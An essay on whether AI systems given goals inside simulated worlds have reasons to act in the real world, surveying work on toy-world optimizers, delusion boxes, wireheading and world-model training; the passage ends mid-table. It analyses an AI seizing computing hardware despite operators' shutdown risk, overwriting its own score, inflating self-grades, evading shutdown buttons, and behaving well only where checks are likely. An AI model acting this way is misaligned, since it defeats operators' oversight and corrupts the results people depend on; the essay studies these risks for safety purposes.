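# Whether an AI that does not care about the real world still has reason to act on policies it verifies in a virtual model

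## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Designers can give an AI system a goal that concerns only a simulated world. The simulation might contain a bridge, a population of cells or a grid of black and white squares, and the AI's score depends only on what happens there. Several writers on AI safety have proposed such systems. An AI that places no value on anything in our world would seem to have no motive to interfere with it, and people could still copy its useful results. But the AI runs on a real computer and real people read its output, so the arrangement is less self-contained than it sounds.

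Suppose a firm of engineers wants to build a bridge over a river. The firm writes a simulation of the river, including its banks, winds and expected traffic, and has an AI propose designs. The simulation tests each design over a hundred years of weather and traffic, and the AI's score is the fraction of those years in which the bridge stood and carried traffic. Nothing else affects the score, including the price of steel, the firm's opinion and the real river. After many attempts, the AI finds a design that scores 1. Does it now have any reason to see the bridge built?

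### The vocabulary, by way of the bridge

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. The bridge AI is an agent in this minimal sense, which doesn't require feelings or consciousness, because it observes scores and chooses designs. Its *objective* is the standard by which it ranks outcomes, which here is the score. A system scored on something may not pursue it, but in the bridge case we assume that it does, so that we can see what follows from the objective alone.

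The AI usually can't be sure how a design will fare before it submits it. The standard account of choice under uncertainty gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks actions by *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the results. In symbols, with a for an action and o for an outcome,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

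Suppose a suspension bridge has a 90% chance of lasting the century (score 1) and a 10% chance of collapsing halfway through (score 0.5). Its expected utility is 0.95. An arch that is certain to last but has to close for three years of repairs has an expected utility of 0.97. An agent that maximizes expected utility submits the arch.

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Building and running a large bridge requires many such rules, such as closing the deck to lorries when the wind passes a certain speed, tightening a cable when its sensor reports slack, or stopping the concrete pour if the footing sinks more than two centimetres. The AI can search for these rules as well as for the shape of the span, which is not itself a policy. The AI also has its own policy, which governs what it tries next after a failure. This is easy to confuse with the bridge's policy.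 The question is whether the AI, following its own policy, has any reason to apply the bridge's policy to a real bridge.

The simulated river is a *virtual model*, a simulated or formally described world in which the AI tries out policies. It may resemble ours closely or not at all. A *virtual objective* is a goal whose score depends only on what happens in the virtual model. *Verification* means checking, by simulation or by proof, that a policy meets a stated condition in the model. A bridge that survives ten thousand simulated storms has been verified by simulation, but it could still collapse in the next one. A proof that no wind below a given speed can bring the bridge down covers every case the model allows. Both results apply only to the model, so if the programmers forgot about rust, the bridge has been verified only for a world without rust.

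Finally, an agent is *indifferent* between outcomes when it gives them all the same value, so that none of them is a reason for or against an action. In *Utility indifference*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The detonator alone doesn't make the AI behave, because it gives the AI a motive to take control of the explosives or the person. As a remedy, Armstrong explores engineering the AI to be indifferent.

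For the bridge AI, the indifference falls out of the objective. Write v for everything that happens in the virtual model and r for everything that happens in reality. A virtual objective assigns utility by v alone, so U(v, r) = V(v), and the expected utility of an action becomes

EU(a) = Σ P(v | a) × V(v), summed over all virtual histories v.

The AI's utilities depend only on v, so two actions that lead to the same probabilities for v have the same expected utility, however much their effects on r differ. The real bridge may be built safely, never be built, or collapse under a school bus, and the AI ranks these outcomes equally if the virtual bridge fares the same in each case. This indifference protects the people on the bus only in that the AI has no reason to hurt them, since it has no reason to spare them either.

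V no longer depends on the real world, but P(v | a) still could, if something the AI does in the real world changes what happens in the model. The AI would then have an *instrumental reason* to act, which is a reason to do one thing because it helps to achieve another thing that the AI values. Such reasons are common inside the model. For example, the AI places no value on gravel, but it digs virtual gravel out of the virtual riverbank because deeper footings keep the bridge up. Whether the AI can also have instrumental reasons to act in the real world depends on whether its objective is about the physical computer that runs the simulation or about a mathematical process that no event in our world can change.

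### Reasons, causes and foresight

Someone who asks "Will an indifferent AI do anything in the real world?" could want to know about the AI's reasons, the causes of what happens, or the AI's knowledge.

The AI has a reason to act in reality if its own objective favours doing so. This depends on what its utilities depend on and what its actions can influence. Other people's reasons don't count as the AI's. For example, the firm has an excellent reason to build the bridge because people want to cross the river, and the AI's verified design gives the firm some evidence that the bridge will stand, but that reason belongs to the firm.

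Something can cause a policy to take effect in the real world even if the AI has no reason to want that. An engineer might read a design and order the steel, or a programmer might connect the AI's output directly to the motors that tension the cables on an existing bridge, so that a policy starts adjusting real cables as soon as the AI produces it. Both are cases of *deployment*, which means putting a policy or design found in the model to use in the real world. In the second case, the AI acts on the real world in an ordinary sense of "acts", even though its objective may still include nothing about the real world.

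Foresight is the AI's ability to tell what would follow if somebody deployed the policy. If the firm loaded the simulation with survey data, the AI might be able to work out that the real bridge would rust through in its twentieth winter. That knowledge gives it no reason to warn anyone. The firm could still build from the AI's drawings even if the AI knew nothing about the world outside the simulation, not even that it has rivers.

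So a real bridge built to the AI's design doesn't show that the AI was after a real bridge, and a real bridge may still fall down even if the AI doesn't care about real bridges. Much of the disagreement about these systems comes from answering one of the questions and taking the others as settled.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

The expected utility formula rests on an unstated assumption that the agent can be separated from the world it acts on. You list the actions, work out what would result from each, and pick the best. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what this assumption makes possible and what goes wrong without it. Demski and Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI.

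Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes in button presses and gives back pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he is clever enough to work out what each sequence of buttons would do in any given game. Because he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself and can regard himself as an atom that never changes. In principle, he can then simply choose the input with the highest output.

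Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her decision is itself a fact about the environment. Since she will take only one action, it's unclear what it means to compare that action with the ones she won't take. She is smaller than her world and can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter herself, and her parts can go wrong.

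Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. No computer can run AIXI itself, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

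The bridge AI resembles Alexei in its relation to the simulated river, but it is in Emmy's position in relation to the real world. Like Alexei, it is outside the simulation. The channel through which it submits designs serves as its controller, and the score is what it sees on its screen. Like Emmy, it is a pattern of electrical activity in a machine that somebody paid for and can switch off. Its designers may have written it to reason as Alexei does, but it still runs on that machine.

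The early proposals favoured a hybrid in which the designers put a description of the AI inside the virtual model, so that the AI is an Emmy relative to the simulation as well. It can then act on the virtual world, and even rebuild itself there, by the simulation's rules.

### Where the idea came from

In March 2011, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, played a game in a thread called *The Friendly AI Game*. Players proposed a utility function for a superhuman AI, and others explained how it would lead to disaster. The opening post describes a suggestion from a London meet-up to build an AI that cares only about some small geographical area. A participant known as Cipergoth replied that such an AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving its small area. The objection is that the AI would have an instrumental reason to use up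 everything outside the area, even though it doesn't care about any of it, because those resources could improve the area.

A commenter called cousin_it proposed starting the AI in a sandbox universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The AI would have a prior (the probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence) on which that mathematical structure is all that exists. Its utility function would reward spelling out the answer to a formally specified question at a fixed spot on the grid. Its operators would run it for many cycles, stop it, and read the answer.

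cousin_it hoped to get answers to hard mathematical questions, such as short proofs of theorems or a fast algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Another commenter, Alexandros, thought the design might avoid a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, in which an AI built to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers to work on it.

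Others doubted the AI's usefulness more than its safety. Kaj Sotala objected that without information about the world the AI would be a theorem-prover, and couldn't even translate a book from English into Finnish. Wei Dai asked why anyone would simulate a universe when an ordinary theorem-prover would do. cousin_it answered that an AI in its own universe could improve itself, and that the universe gives the words "action" and "utility function" a precise meaning. That is a fair answer to Wei Dai, though he pointed out that a theorem-prover can also write a better theorem-prover and hand over to it. Sotala's objection holds as long as the simulated universe looks nothing like our world.

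In Armstrong's version, the virtual world resembles ours. *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* starts from the weakness of security measures such as sealed boxes, which are only as reliable as our understanding of physics. A model is at least exactly true of itself, and a computer program is a model that people try to implement exactly. Armstrong therefore places the AI in a virtual machine, gives it a complete model of that machine, including the AI, and defines its utility function over the virtual world. In case the machine misbehaves, the AI also has an incentive to shut down when it detects outside influence. *AIs in virtual worlds* develops this incentive further.

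Armstrong wanted solutions that people could study and reuse. Given a library of possible drugs and the details of a site on a protein, the AI returns the compounds that bind there in the model. Not all of them will bind in reality, but he expects that people would probably find one that does among the top thousand, or else learn that their model of molecules is badly wrong. He calls this "testing models to destruction". An AI asked to improve an economy might set interest rates at minus one per cent, and its users would have to decide whether this was an insight or the result of a flaw in the model. If it was a flaw, they would fix the model and run the AI again.

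Armstrong concedes that studying a powerful AI's strangest ideas is generally unwise, but he thinks this AI wouldn't waste resources on exploiting its readers, because it doesn't care about their world. He limits this claim to the AI's reasons and doesn't extend it to what happens when people use the solutions. He also warns that the danger grows as the virtual world comes closer to the real one.

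Alex Mennen's July 2018 post, *Safely and Usefully Spectating on AIs Optimizing Over Toy Worlds*, which MIRI (2018) listed in its August newsletter, goes further towards practical engineering. The toy world has physics and materials close enough to ours that a design which works there should work here. The AI designs things in the toy world, and people build copies in the real one. When a copy fails, they find the difference between toy physics and real physics that explains the failure, correct the toy world and try again. The firm with the bridge is following this procedure.

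Mennen hoped that AIs of this kind would do useful engineering, and that if developers moved towards building them, more dangerous AIs might arrive later. He raised the possibility that people could set such an AI the engineering task of designing a more capable successor, then inspect the result before deciding whether to run it. This would work only if someone could first formally define what it means to optimize only over toy worlds, so that the successor could inherit the restriction. He thought these AIs could not work out how to stop other people from building dangerous AI, since that requires reasoning about the real world.

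## What the objective refers to: a physical computer or an abstract computation

Mennen's restriction to toy worlds needs a definition because "the AI tries to get a certain result in the toy world" can have two meanings, both described in his post. The AI could be a physical program that tries to bring the computer running the toy world into a certain state. Or it could be an abstract computational process that tries to get a certain result in the toy world, which is another abstract process it interacts with.

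On the *physical reading*, the bridge AI's objective is about electrical charges in the firm's computer. On the *abstract reading*, it is about a mathematical process, which no event in our world can change. Similarly, rewiring a pocket calculator could make it display 57 when someone enters 7 × 8, but the product would still be 56.

The formula U(v, r) = V(v) treats the virtual history v as separate from the real history r. On the physical reading, however, "the virtual bridge stood for a hundred years" just describes what some memory cells did, so v is a part of r. The AI can affect those cells by submitting a good design, but also by overwriting them, moving the simulation to a sturdier machine, or stopping the operators from cutting the power. On the abstract reading, overwriting a memory cell only means that the computer no longer represents the computation correctly. Mennen thought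 that AIs that fit the abstract reading would generally be safer.

### Why a digital goal still calls for matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure. Humans evolved above ground and have no built-in drive concerning what lies a hundred metres below it, but we dig enormous pit mines because we want things that contain metal. We don't eat fermented grass, but we make a great deal of it to feed to cattle. Similarly, an AI with no interest in the physical world could use matter and energy to build more computers, cool its processors, and send out probes for further resources.

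In the standard example, which is older, an AI turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and kills everyone in the process. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short wiki entry, tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) didn't think every AI with a mathematical task would do this. An AI that works on the hypothesis because someone asked it to, and that cares about people's wishes in general, would notice that destroying the solar system defeats the purpose. The catastrophe happens when the designers make the proof the AI's highest goal, perhaps its only one. People want a proof so that somebody can read it, and they wouldn't sacrifice everything else for it, but giving the machine the goal by itself leaves out this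 context. A virtual objective leaves out context in the same way, because it gives the AI only a score when the firm wants a design that people can use.

The argument from computing resources depends on two conditions, which Fox gives in *Computronium*, a reference entry named after hypothetical matter arranged for computing. More computing power must make the AI better at achieving its goal, and gathering it must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better elsewhere. A purely mathematical goal easily meets both conditions, so Fox calls it the most direct illustration. Yudkowsky adds that once an AI has proved a theorem, no later event can unprove it, so the AI has no further reason to protect itself or expand. By then, however, it could already have used up the solar system to find the proof.

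The hypothesis in the Riemann example is purely mathematical, so no amount of hardware can make it true or false. Hardware can affect whether and when a machine proves it, which is an event in our world. The same distinction applies to chess. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a chess machine that takes apart our infrastructure and our bodies to enlarge its circuits, and smashes a rival machine likely to beat it. If the machine's objective concerns chess positions as mathematical objects, smashing the rival gains it nothing, because the rules of chess don't count that as checkmate, though more circuits would still help it find better moves.

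### The dispute over the AI's own thinking

A commenter under Mennen's post argued that even if the AI treats the toy world as an abstract process, it could use more computing power for itself. It could then search more widely and probably do better, without changing the toy world. The commenter said that to prevent this, the designers would need an AI whose goal is the result of running itself unmodified and with no extra computing power, which seemed very hard to get.

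Mennen replied by treating the AI as part of the abstract process too, so that the AI and the toy world are both mathematical objects that people simulate and watch. If the AI manipulated these people into running a similar AI on a bigger machine, the bigger AI would have more influence over their simulation, but the abstract AI would have no more influence over the abstract toy world than before.

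The commenter found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences, so Mennen gave an example. Mennen described a mathematical structure consisting of a small world with physics much like ours. It contains an AI that runs on idealized hardware and tries to give the rest of the small world some property. People simulate this world to copy what the AI builds. The mathematical structure includes no spectators or spare machines outside the small world, so a scheme to trick spectators would waste computing steps, and the AI would discard it. An accurate simulation of that AI must then discard it too. The commenter said that this was clearer but was not sure which beliefs it had changed.

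The charge of fatalism doesn't seem to be a special problem for Mennen. A deterministic chess program's code and the position also determine its move, but we can still explain the move by saying that the program compared the alternatives and preferred this one. An abstract AI can have preferences in the same way, although none of its options can affect anything outside the structure.

The commenter's first objection is harder to answer because it raises a case between the two readings. Suppose the AI takes the toy river to be a mathematical object but takes itself to be the machine in the firm's basement. How well a design would perform is then a mathematical fact, but the machine still chooses which design to submit, and with a second processor it might choose a better one. The AI has no reason to overwrite the score, since that would not keep the abstract bridge up, but it still has a reason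 to acquire resources such as processors.

Mennen's reply therefore works only if the AI, as well as the toy world, is treated as an abstract computation. This doesn't require the AI to have a self-image. A chess program has none, and it never acts to get a faster processor because its search compares only moves. The problem arises when an AI can model the basement. Such an AI could truthfully describe itself as a machine that uses electricity or as an algorithm with a certain number of steps to run. Both descriptions fit the same events, and no further fact about the machine determines which one should guide its choices. The designers therefore have to build in the rule that the AI compares only what the algorithm could output within its allotted steps.

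One way to do this is Armstrong's proposal to put a complete description of the AI inside the virtual model. The AI can still increase its computing power there by turning virtual sand into virtual processors, using whatever resources the rules require. The firm's machine then has to simulate those processors, which may take a very long time, but the AI's objective gives it no reason to mind the delay.

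Mennen's conclusion holds only if the simulation is accurate. A leak from our world into the running simulation, such as a hardware fault, would make the machine depart from the abstract process. When another commenter raised leaks in general, Mennen was more worried about leaks into the simulation than leaks out of it. Leaks out are unavoidable, since somebody reads the result, but he held that the AI would have no incentive to exploit them. He thought enough error detection and correction should be able to prevent leaks in, though he said he was no expert on hardware.

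### What extra hardware is worth

Suppose the bridge AI has a week on the firm's machine and a 0.6 chance of finding a design that scores 1. If it fails, it scores 0. It could raise the chance to 0.9 by breaking into a data centre.

On the physical reading, expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the data centre is worth 0.3. That is enough to justify a good deal of risk. Let q be the probability that the operators catch the AI in the attempt and switch it off with a score of 0. Breaking in still pays as long as

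0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.6,

which means for any q below one third. The halfway arrangement gives the same numbers, because the better-equipped machine submits a better design to the abstract river.

If the AI is also abstract, the 0.6 is its uncertainty about how a particular calculation comes out. That calculation has a week's worth of steps by definition. A longer search on the data centre would be a different calculation, and its 0.9 would not count towards the objective, so the AI would gain nothing from the break-in. If planning the break-in uses up steps that the AI could have spent on bridges, its chance of success might fall to 0.58, which gives it a slight reason to leave the data centre alone.

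| How the AI treats itself and the toy world | Keep to the firm's machine | Break into the data centre | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself as a machine, the toy world as computer memory | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Itself as a machine, the toy world as mathematics | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Itself as an algorithm with fixed steps, the toy world as mathematics | 0.6 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

The AI gains 0.3 from breaking in if the physical reading is right and loses 0.02 if the fully abstract one is. Suppose it is unsure which is right, gives them probabilities p and 1 − p, and weighs the outcomes accordingly. Its expected gain from breaking in is then 0.3p − 0.02(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one sixteenth, so an AI that is 90% confident of the abstract reading would still break in.

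Even full confidence doesn't guarantee restraint if plotting doesn't set back the AI's objective. Plotting and not plotting then satisfy the objective equally well, so it doesn't determine which one the AI chooses. Yudkowsky considered a similar case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which an AI has already achieved its only goal and finds every action equally worthless. He thought it would most likely become inactive, fixate on a leftover subgoal, or act at random.

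### Making a program run and making it give a certain answer

An objective can mention only a computation and still be entirely about the physical world. Tamsin Leake's *insulated goal-program* is a deliberate example. Leake splits building a beneficial AI into two tasks. The first is to build a very intelligent AI whose goal is to run a certain program, the goal-program. The second is to write the goal-program so that running it produces something valuable. For instance, it might simulate researchers who have as much time as they need to work out what a good future would be.

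The goal-program is "insulated" because the AI has no reason to change it. An altered program would be a different program, and running that wouldn't satisfy the goal. Making the program deterministic strengthens the insulation, since it then takes no input that the AI could manipulate. Its programmers can therefore write it without having to outwit a superintelligence.

The insulation does not protect anything outside the program. Leake expects the AI to run the program whatever the consequences, and to turn everything that exists into computers for that purpose. Leake accepts the loss of the physical world in the hope that people, or at least their values, survive inside the program.

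Suppose the goal were instead to make the program's output be X. On the abstract reading, a deterministic program without inputs has only one possible output, just as 7 × 8 does, and the AI cannot change it. On the physical reading, the AI should get the machine to print X, and the easiest way may be to edit the program or replace the printer. Like "make this program run", this physical goal gives the AI reasons to seize hardware, but it also gives the AI reasons to corrupt the program instead of keeping it intact.

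A virtual objective of the kind Mennen wanted has a different form. Let D(x) be the score that the simulation D assigns to a design x. The task is to find an x for which D(x) is high. D is fixed, and the AI chooses only x. The objective does not require D to run on any particular machine or a screen to show a high number. It also does not specify how much computing the search for x may use, so the argument from resources can still apply.

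One commenter on Leake's proposal said that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of running a program. Another answered that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents in which losses depend on which programs are running, supplies a rough first version of a method. That theory would suit Leake's purpose, but someone who wants the AI to leave our computers alone needs an objective that does not depend on which programs are physically running.

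### An objective over received signals

On Mennen's two readings, the score stands for the contents of a memory or for a mathematical fact. An AI's objective could also be about the signal itself, the number that reaches the AI on the score channel, whatever produced it.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied such objectives with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and its environment. The box initially passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action and so choose what it will see. They asked which of four idealized agents, all variations on AIXI, would use the box.

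An agent that maximizes reward receives the reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to deliver the maximum of 1 for ever. Let p be the agent's probability that a working box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without one. Using the box is worth at least p. Ignoring it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. Using the box therefore wins once

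p > 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as confident as it needs to be, so it ends up using the box.

Two of the other agents also use the box. One recognizes its goal by its observations, and it can produce those observations faster than it can reach the goal. The other tries to predict its own inputs, so it makes them monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility grows as it rules out possible environments, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it wrote itself.

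An objective that refers to a signal gives an AI reason to act in the real world at least as readily as one that refers to a physical computer, even if the AI can feed itself perfect scores. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that can die. The environment can read and rewrite its code, so the agent could lose its supply of rewards. In their simplified case, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact. They mostly argued for these results rather than fully proving them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) raises a similar concern with a different argument. A University of Oxford article, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the consequence: under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people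 for energy and leave none for growing food.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a remedy for self-delusion in which the agent computes its utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from all its past actions and observations, then evaluates the state of the environment according to that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness, which a film of contented dogs would not improve, and he judges it by what he believes about them rather than by what he sees at that moment.

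Hibbard's first worked example uses an environment with three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. The agent observes s and v, but never r. At each step it guesses the value of r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The variable r always takes the value s had one step earlier. A fixed rule sets s from the earlier values of r and v, except that in 1% of steps the result is reversed. The agent can also overwrite its own observations, which is Hibbard's version of the delusion box.

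An agent that observed s at the last step knows r exactly. If it blinded itself for that one step, it could still infer r from older observations, but it would be right only 99% of the time. The longer it stays blind, the more reversals it misses, and its expected utility falls towards 0.5, the same as guessing at random. Replacing its observations of s and v with pleasant values doesn't make its guess match r. The agent's model predicts this, so the agent doesn't use the box.

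Hibbard acknowledges the approach's limits. He demonstrates it with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model. And if the environment is deterministic, an agent that has learned it perfectly gains nothing more by observing it. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that agents without one have simpler problems than self-delusion, such as fatally mistaking one object for another.

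*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that the remedy is limited because some utility functions over states directly favor self-delusion. For example, "the AI's screen shows a standing bridge" describes a state of the world, and a utility function can assign value to that state as it can to any other. Basing utility on a model stops the agent from fooling itself about what it values, but the designers still have to choose the right thing for it to value.

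Toy worlds make that choice easier in one respect. Hibbard notes that when designers know an environment completely, as with chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of the model. The bridge firm wrote the simulated river, so it can do the same. But the simulation is also a pattern in the memory of a computer in the firm's basement, and an accurate model of the basement would include it. Hibbard's method moves the objective from the signal to whatever the signal is about, and it works equally well for the mathematical river and the machine.

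### Which reading a trained system would adopt

So far we have assumed that the designers write the objective down. Developers of current AI systems mostly train them instead. They score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that behaviour like its high-scoring attempts becomes more frequent. What the trained system pursues then depends on what it learned.

In ordinary training on the bridge task, the scores can't distinguish between the readings, because a good design keeps the abstract bridge up, puts the firm's computer into the right state, and sends a 1 down the score channel. Cohen and colleagues argue that when people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

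Simpler AI systems have already learned the wrong goal when two goals coincided in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an agent that learned to run to the right through a video game level instead of collecting the coin that earned it the reward. A medical classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting pneumonia. The paper calls a model a "reward-seeker" if it targets the judgments of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. It also cites evidence that intermediate versions of several leading models, saved during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward without any special prompting. This makes a signal objective a realistic possibility, though a model can think about its grader without making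 the grade its goal.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, treats a motivation as a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to some result. This is a way of predicting behaviour and makes no claim about whether the system has internal parts that represent goals. By that standard, a trained AI has adopted the physical reading if it acts on the data centre when it can and doing so would help the simulated bridge. If it would rather overwrite the number, it has a signal objective.

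Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect something close to a signal objective. Reward is a simple goal, and an AI that pursues it directly needs less instrumental reasoning than an AI with a distant ambition, which would have to work out on every task that a high score serves that ambition. This argument is much weaker against the abstract reading of a toy world than against elaborate hidden goals, because "find an x for which D(x) is high" is also simple and leads to good designs just as directly.

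The outcome changes when the reward signal stops matching what it is meant to measure during training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a setting in which a language model writes a response and grades it between 0 and 1, with the grade serving as its reward. A model that grades honestly averages less than 1 because its answers aren't perfect, while one that always gives itself 1 gets the maximum even if it writes nonsense. The analysis predicts inflated grades, and the experiments confirmed this. Like an agent with a delusion box, the model chooses its own observation. Training rewards that choice directly, so the behavior can arise without the model reasoning its way to it.

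Developers could try to use the same mechanism in the other direction, by giving the bridge AI chances to overwrite its score or borrow a processor and marking down every run in which it took them. This should weed out systems that take those chances openly. It can't rule out a signal objective, because the low mark is itself a signal, and an AI with that objective could learn to leave the score alone only where a check is likely. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

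The alternative is to write the search by hand. A short program can propose a design x, compute D(x), keep the best result so far, and stop after a million tries. Such a program has no goal that could lead it to seek a data centre. But random guessing won't find many good bridges, so a firm that wants results will probably have a trained network propose the designs, and what the network pursues will again depend on what it learned.

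## How a policy chosen in a model comes to be carried out in reality

Suppose the firm's AI follows the fully abstract reading, and the firm connects its output to the cable motors of an existing bridge. At each moment, the AI sends one of three commands: slacken, hold or tighten. Because the AI has nothing at stake, it values "hold" no more than the other two, so it might not leave the cables alone.

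### A tie still produces an action

If all three commands have an expected utility of 0.6, the objective gives no reason to choose one over another, but the program still has to send one. Programmers usually write the choice as an *argmax*, which returns the option with the highest value. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an optimal policy so that, when candidates tie, the argmax always returns the same one. A simple way to do this is to return whichever tied candidate comes first in the list. If a programmer typed the list in the order above, the program slackens the cables at every step until the deck drops into the river. If the programmer typed "hold" first and kept the same objective, the cables never move.

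A program could also break ties at random. Suppose "slacken" and "tighten" each move the tension by one notch and all three commands are equally likely. After 900 commands, the cables will be, on average, about 20 notches from where they started, even though the AI never had a preference about them.

When an agent values two actions equally, a small penalty on one can easily decide between them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on AIs that infer their goals from people's behaviour, considers an agent that can either enter a state in which people can switch it off or find a way around that state. Under a simple version of Armstrong's indifference, the agent gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In one example, going around the off-button is slightly worse for the agent, so it lets people shut it down. If shutting down had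 been slightly worse instead, the agent would presumably have gone around the button, and the paper describes this version of indifference as brittle.

The firm could use this sensitivity by subtracting 0.0001 from the AI's reward for every command except "hold". Keeping still would then be strictly best, so the AI would have a reason to do it and would no longer be indifferent between its commands. Holtman notes that designers can always make an agent indifferent by deleting everything its reward depends on, but that this also removes any connection between the reward and what the agent does. Something else, such as the order of a list, then has to determine its behaviour.

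The slackening program has no reason to lower the deck, only a *disposition* to, meaning that it tends to do so in certain circumstances whether or not this serves its objective. We can't tell a disposition from a reason by behaviour alone because, as Holtman points out, we can declare any behaviour rational by inventing a reward function that gives a point for exactly that behaviour. A better test is to change what a command does in reality while leaving the virtual score unchanged. If an electrician reversed the motors, so that "slacken" tightened the cables, the program would go on sending "slacken", whereas an AI with a reason to lower the deck would switch commands once it found out.

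### Engineers connect a trained policy to a machine

The virtual model in which developers train a policy may be a *world model*, a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what an agent will observe next from its past observations and its actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play the video game Minecraft inside a world model. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and had no contact with the game until the researchers tested it.

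Training begins with the world model. One network compresses each video frame into a compact set of numbers. Another learns to predict the numbers for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. When the researchers feed its predictions back in place of recorded frames, it generates interactive video of new gameplay.

The researchers then add two outputs to this network. One proposes an action for a given task, such as collecting wood, by imitating the recorded players. The other predicts the reward, which depends on whether the task gets done.

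In the last phase, which the paper calls imagination training, the policy practises inside the world model. Each practice run starts from a recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next frame, the policy picks another action, and so on, while the reward output scores the results. A further output, the value estimate v, predicts how much reward will follow from each moment. The algorithm compares this with R, the return that it calculates from the imagined sequence:

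A = R − v.

The algorithm makes the action more likely in that situation if A is zero or more, and less likely if A is negative. It also penalizes the policy for differing too much from the imitation policy it started with. The world model stays fixed during this phase, so the policy can improve its score only by choosing different actions.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the policy in the actual game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that was built on Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recorded players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The diamond rate is low, but experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier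 Dreamer also found diamonds, but that version learned by playing the actual game for up to 100 million steps.

Dreamer 4's world model was imperfect, but the policy's skills still carried over to the real game, Minecraft. A person playing inside the world model attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The model takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into other objects. Minecraft is itself software, though, so the policy did not move anything outside a computer.

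Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the further step with a robot arm in *World-Gymnast*. Their policy is a network that turns a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the eggplant into the blue sink", into arm movements. It had already learned from human demonstrations. To train it more, the researchers gave a video world model a single starting image and an instruction, and let the policy act for up to 40 steps in the video the model generated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then judged whether the arm in the video had done the task, and awarded 1 if it had and 0 if it had not.

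The policy made eight attempts at each task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.62 and each failure about −0.54. The algorithm then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

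The researchers tested the trained policy on a physical arm. For comparison, they trained another copy in a conventional software simulator, which included digital replicas of the test set-ups.

| Task on the physical arm | Before further training | After training in the world model | After training in the software simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
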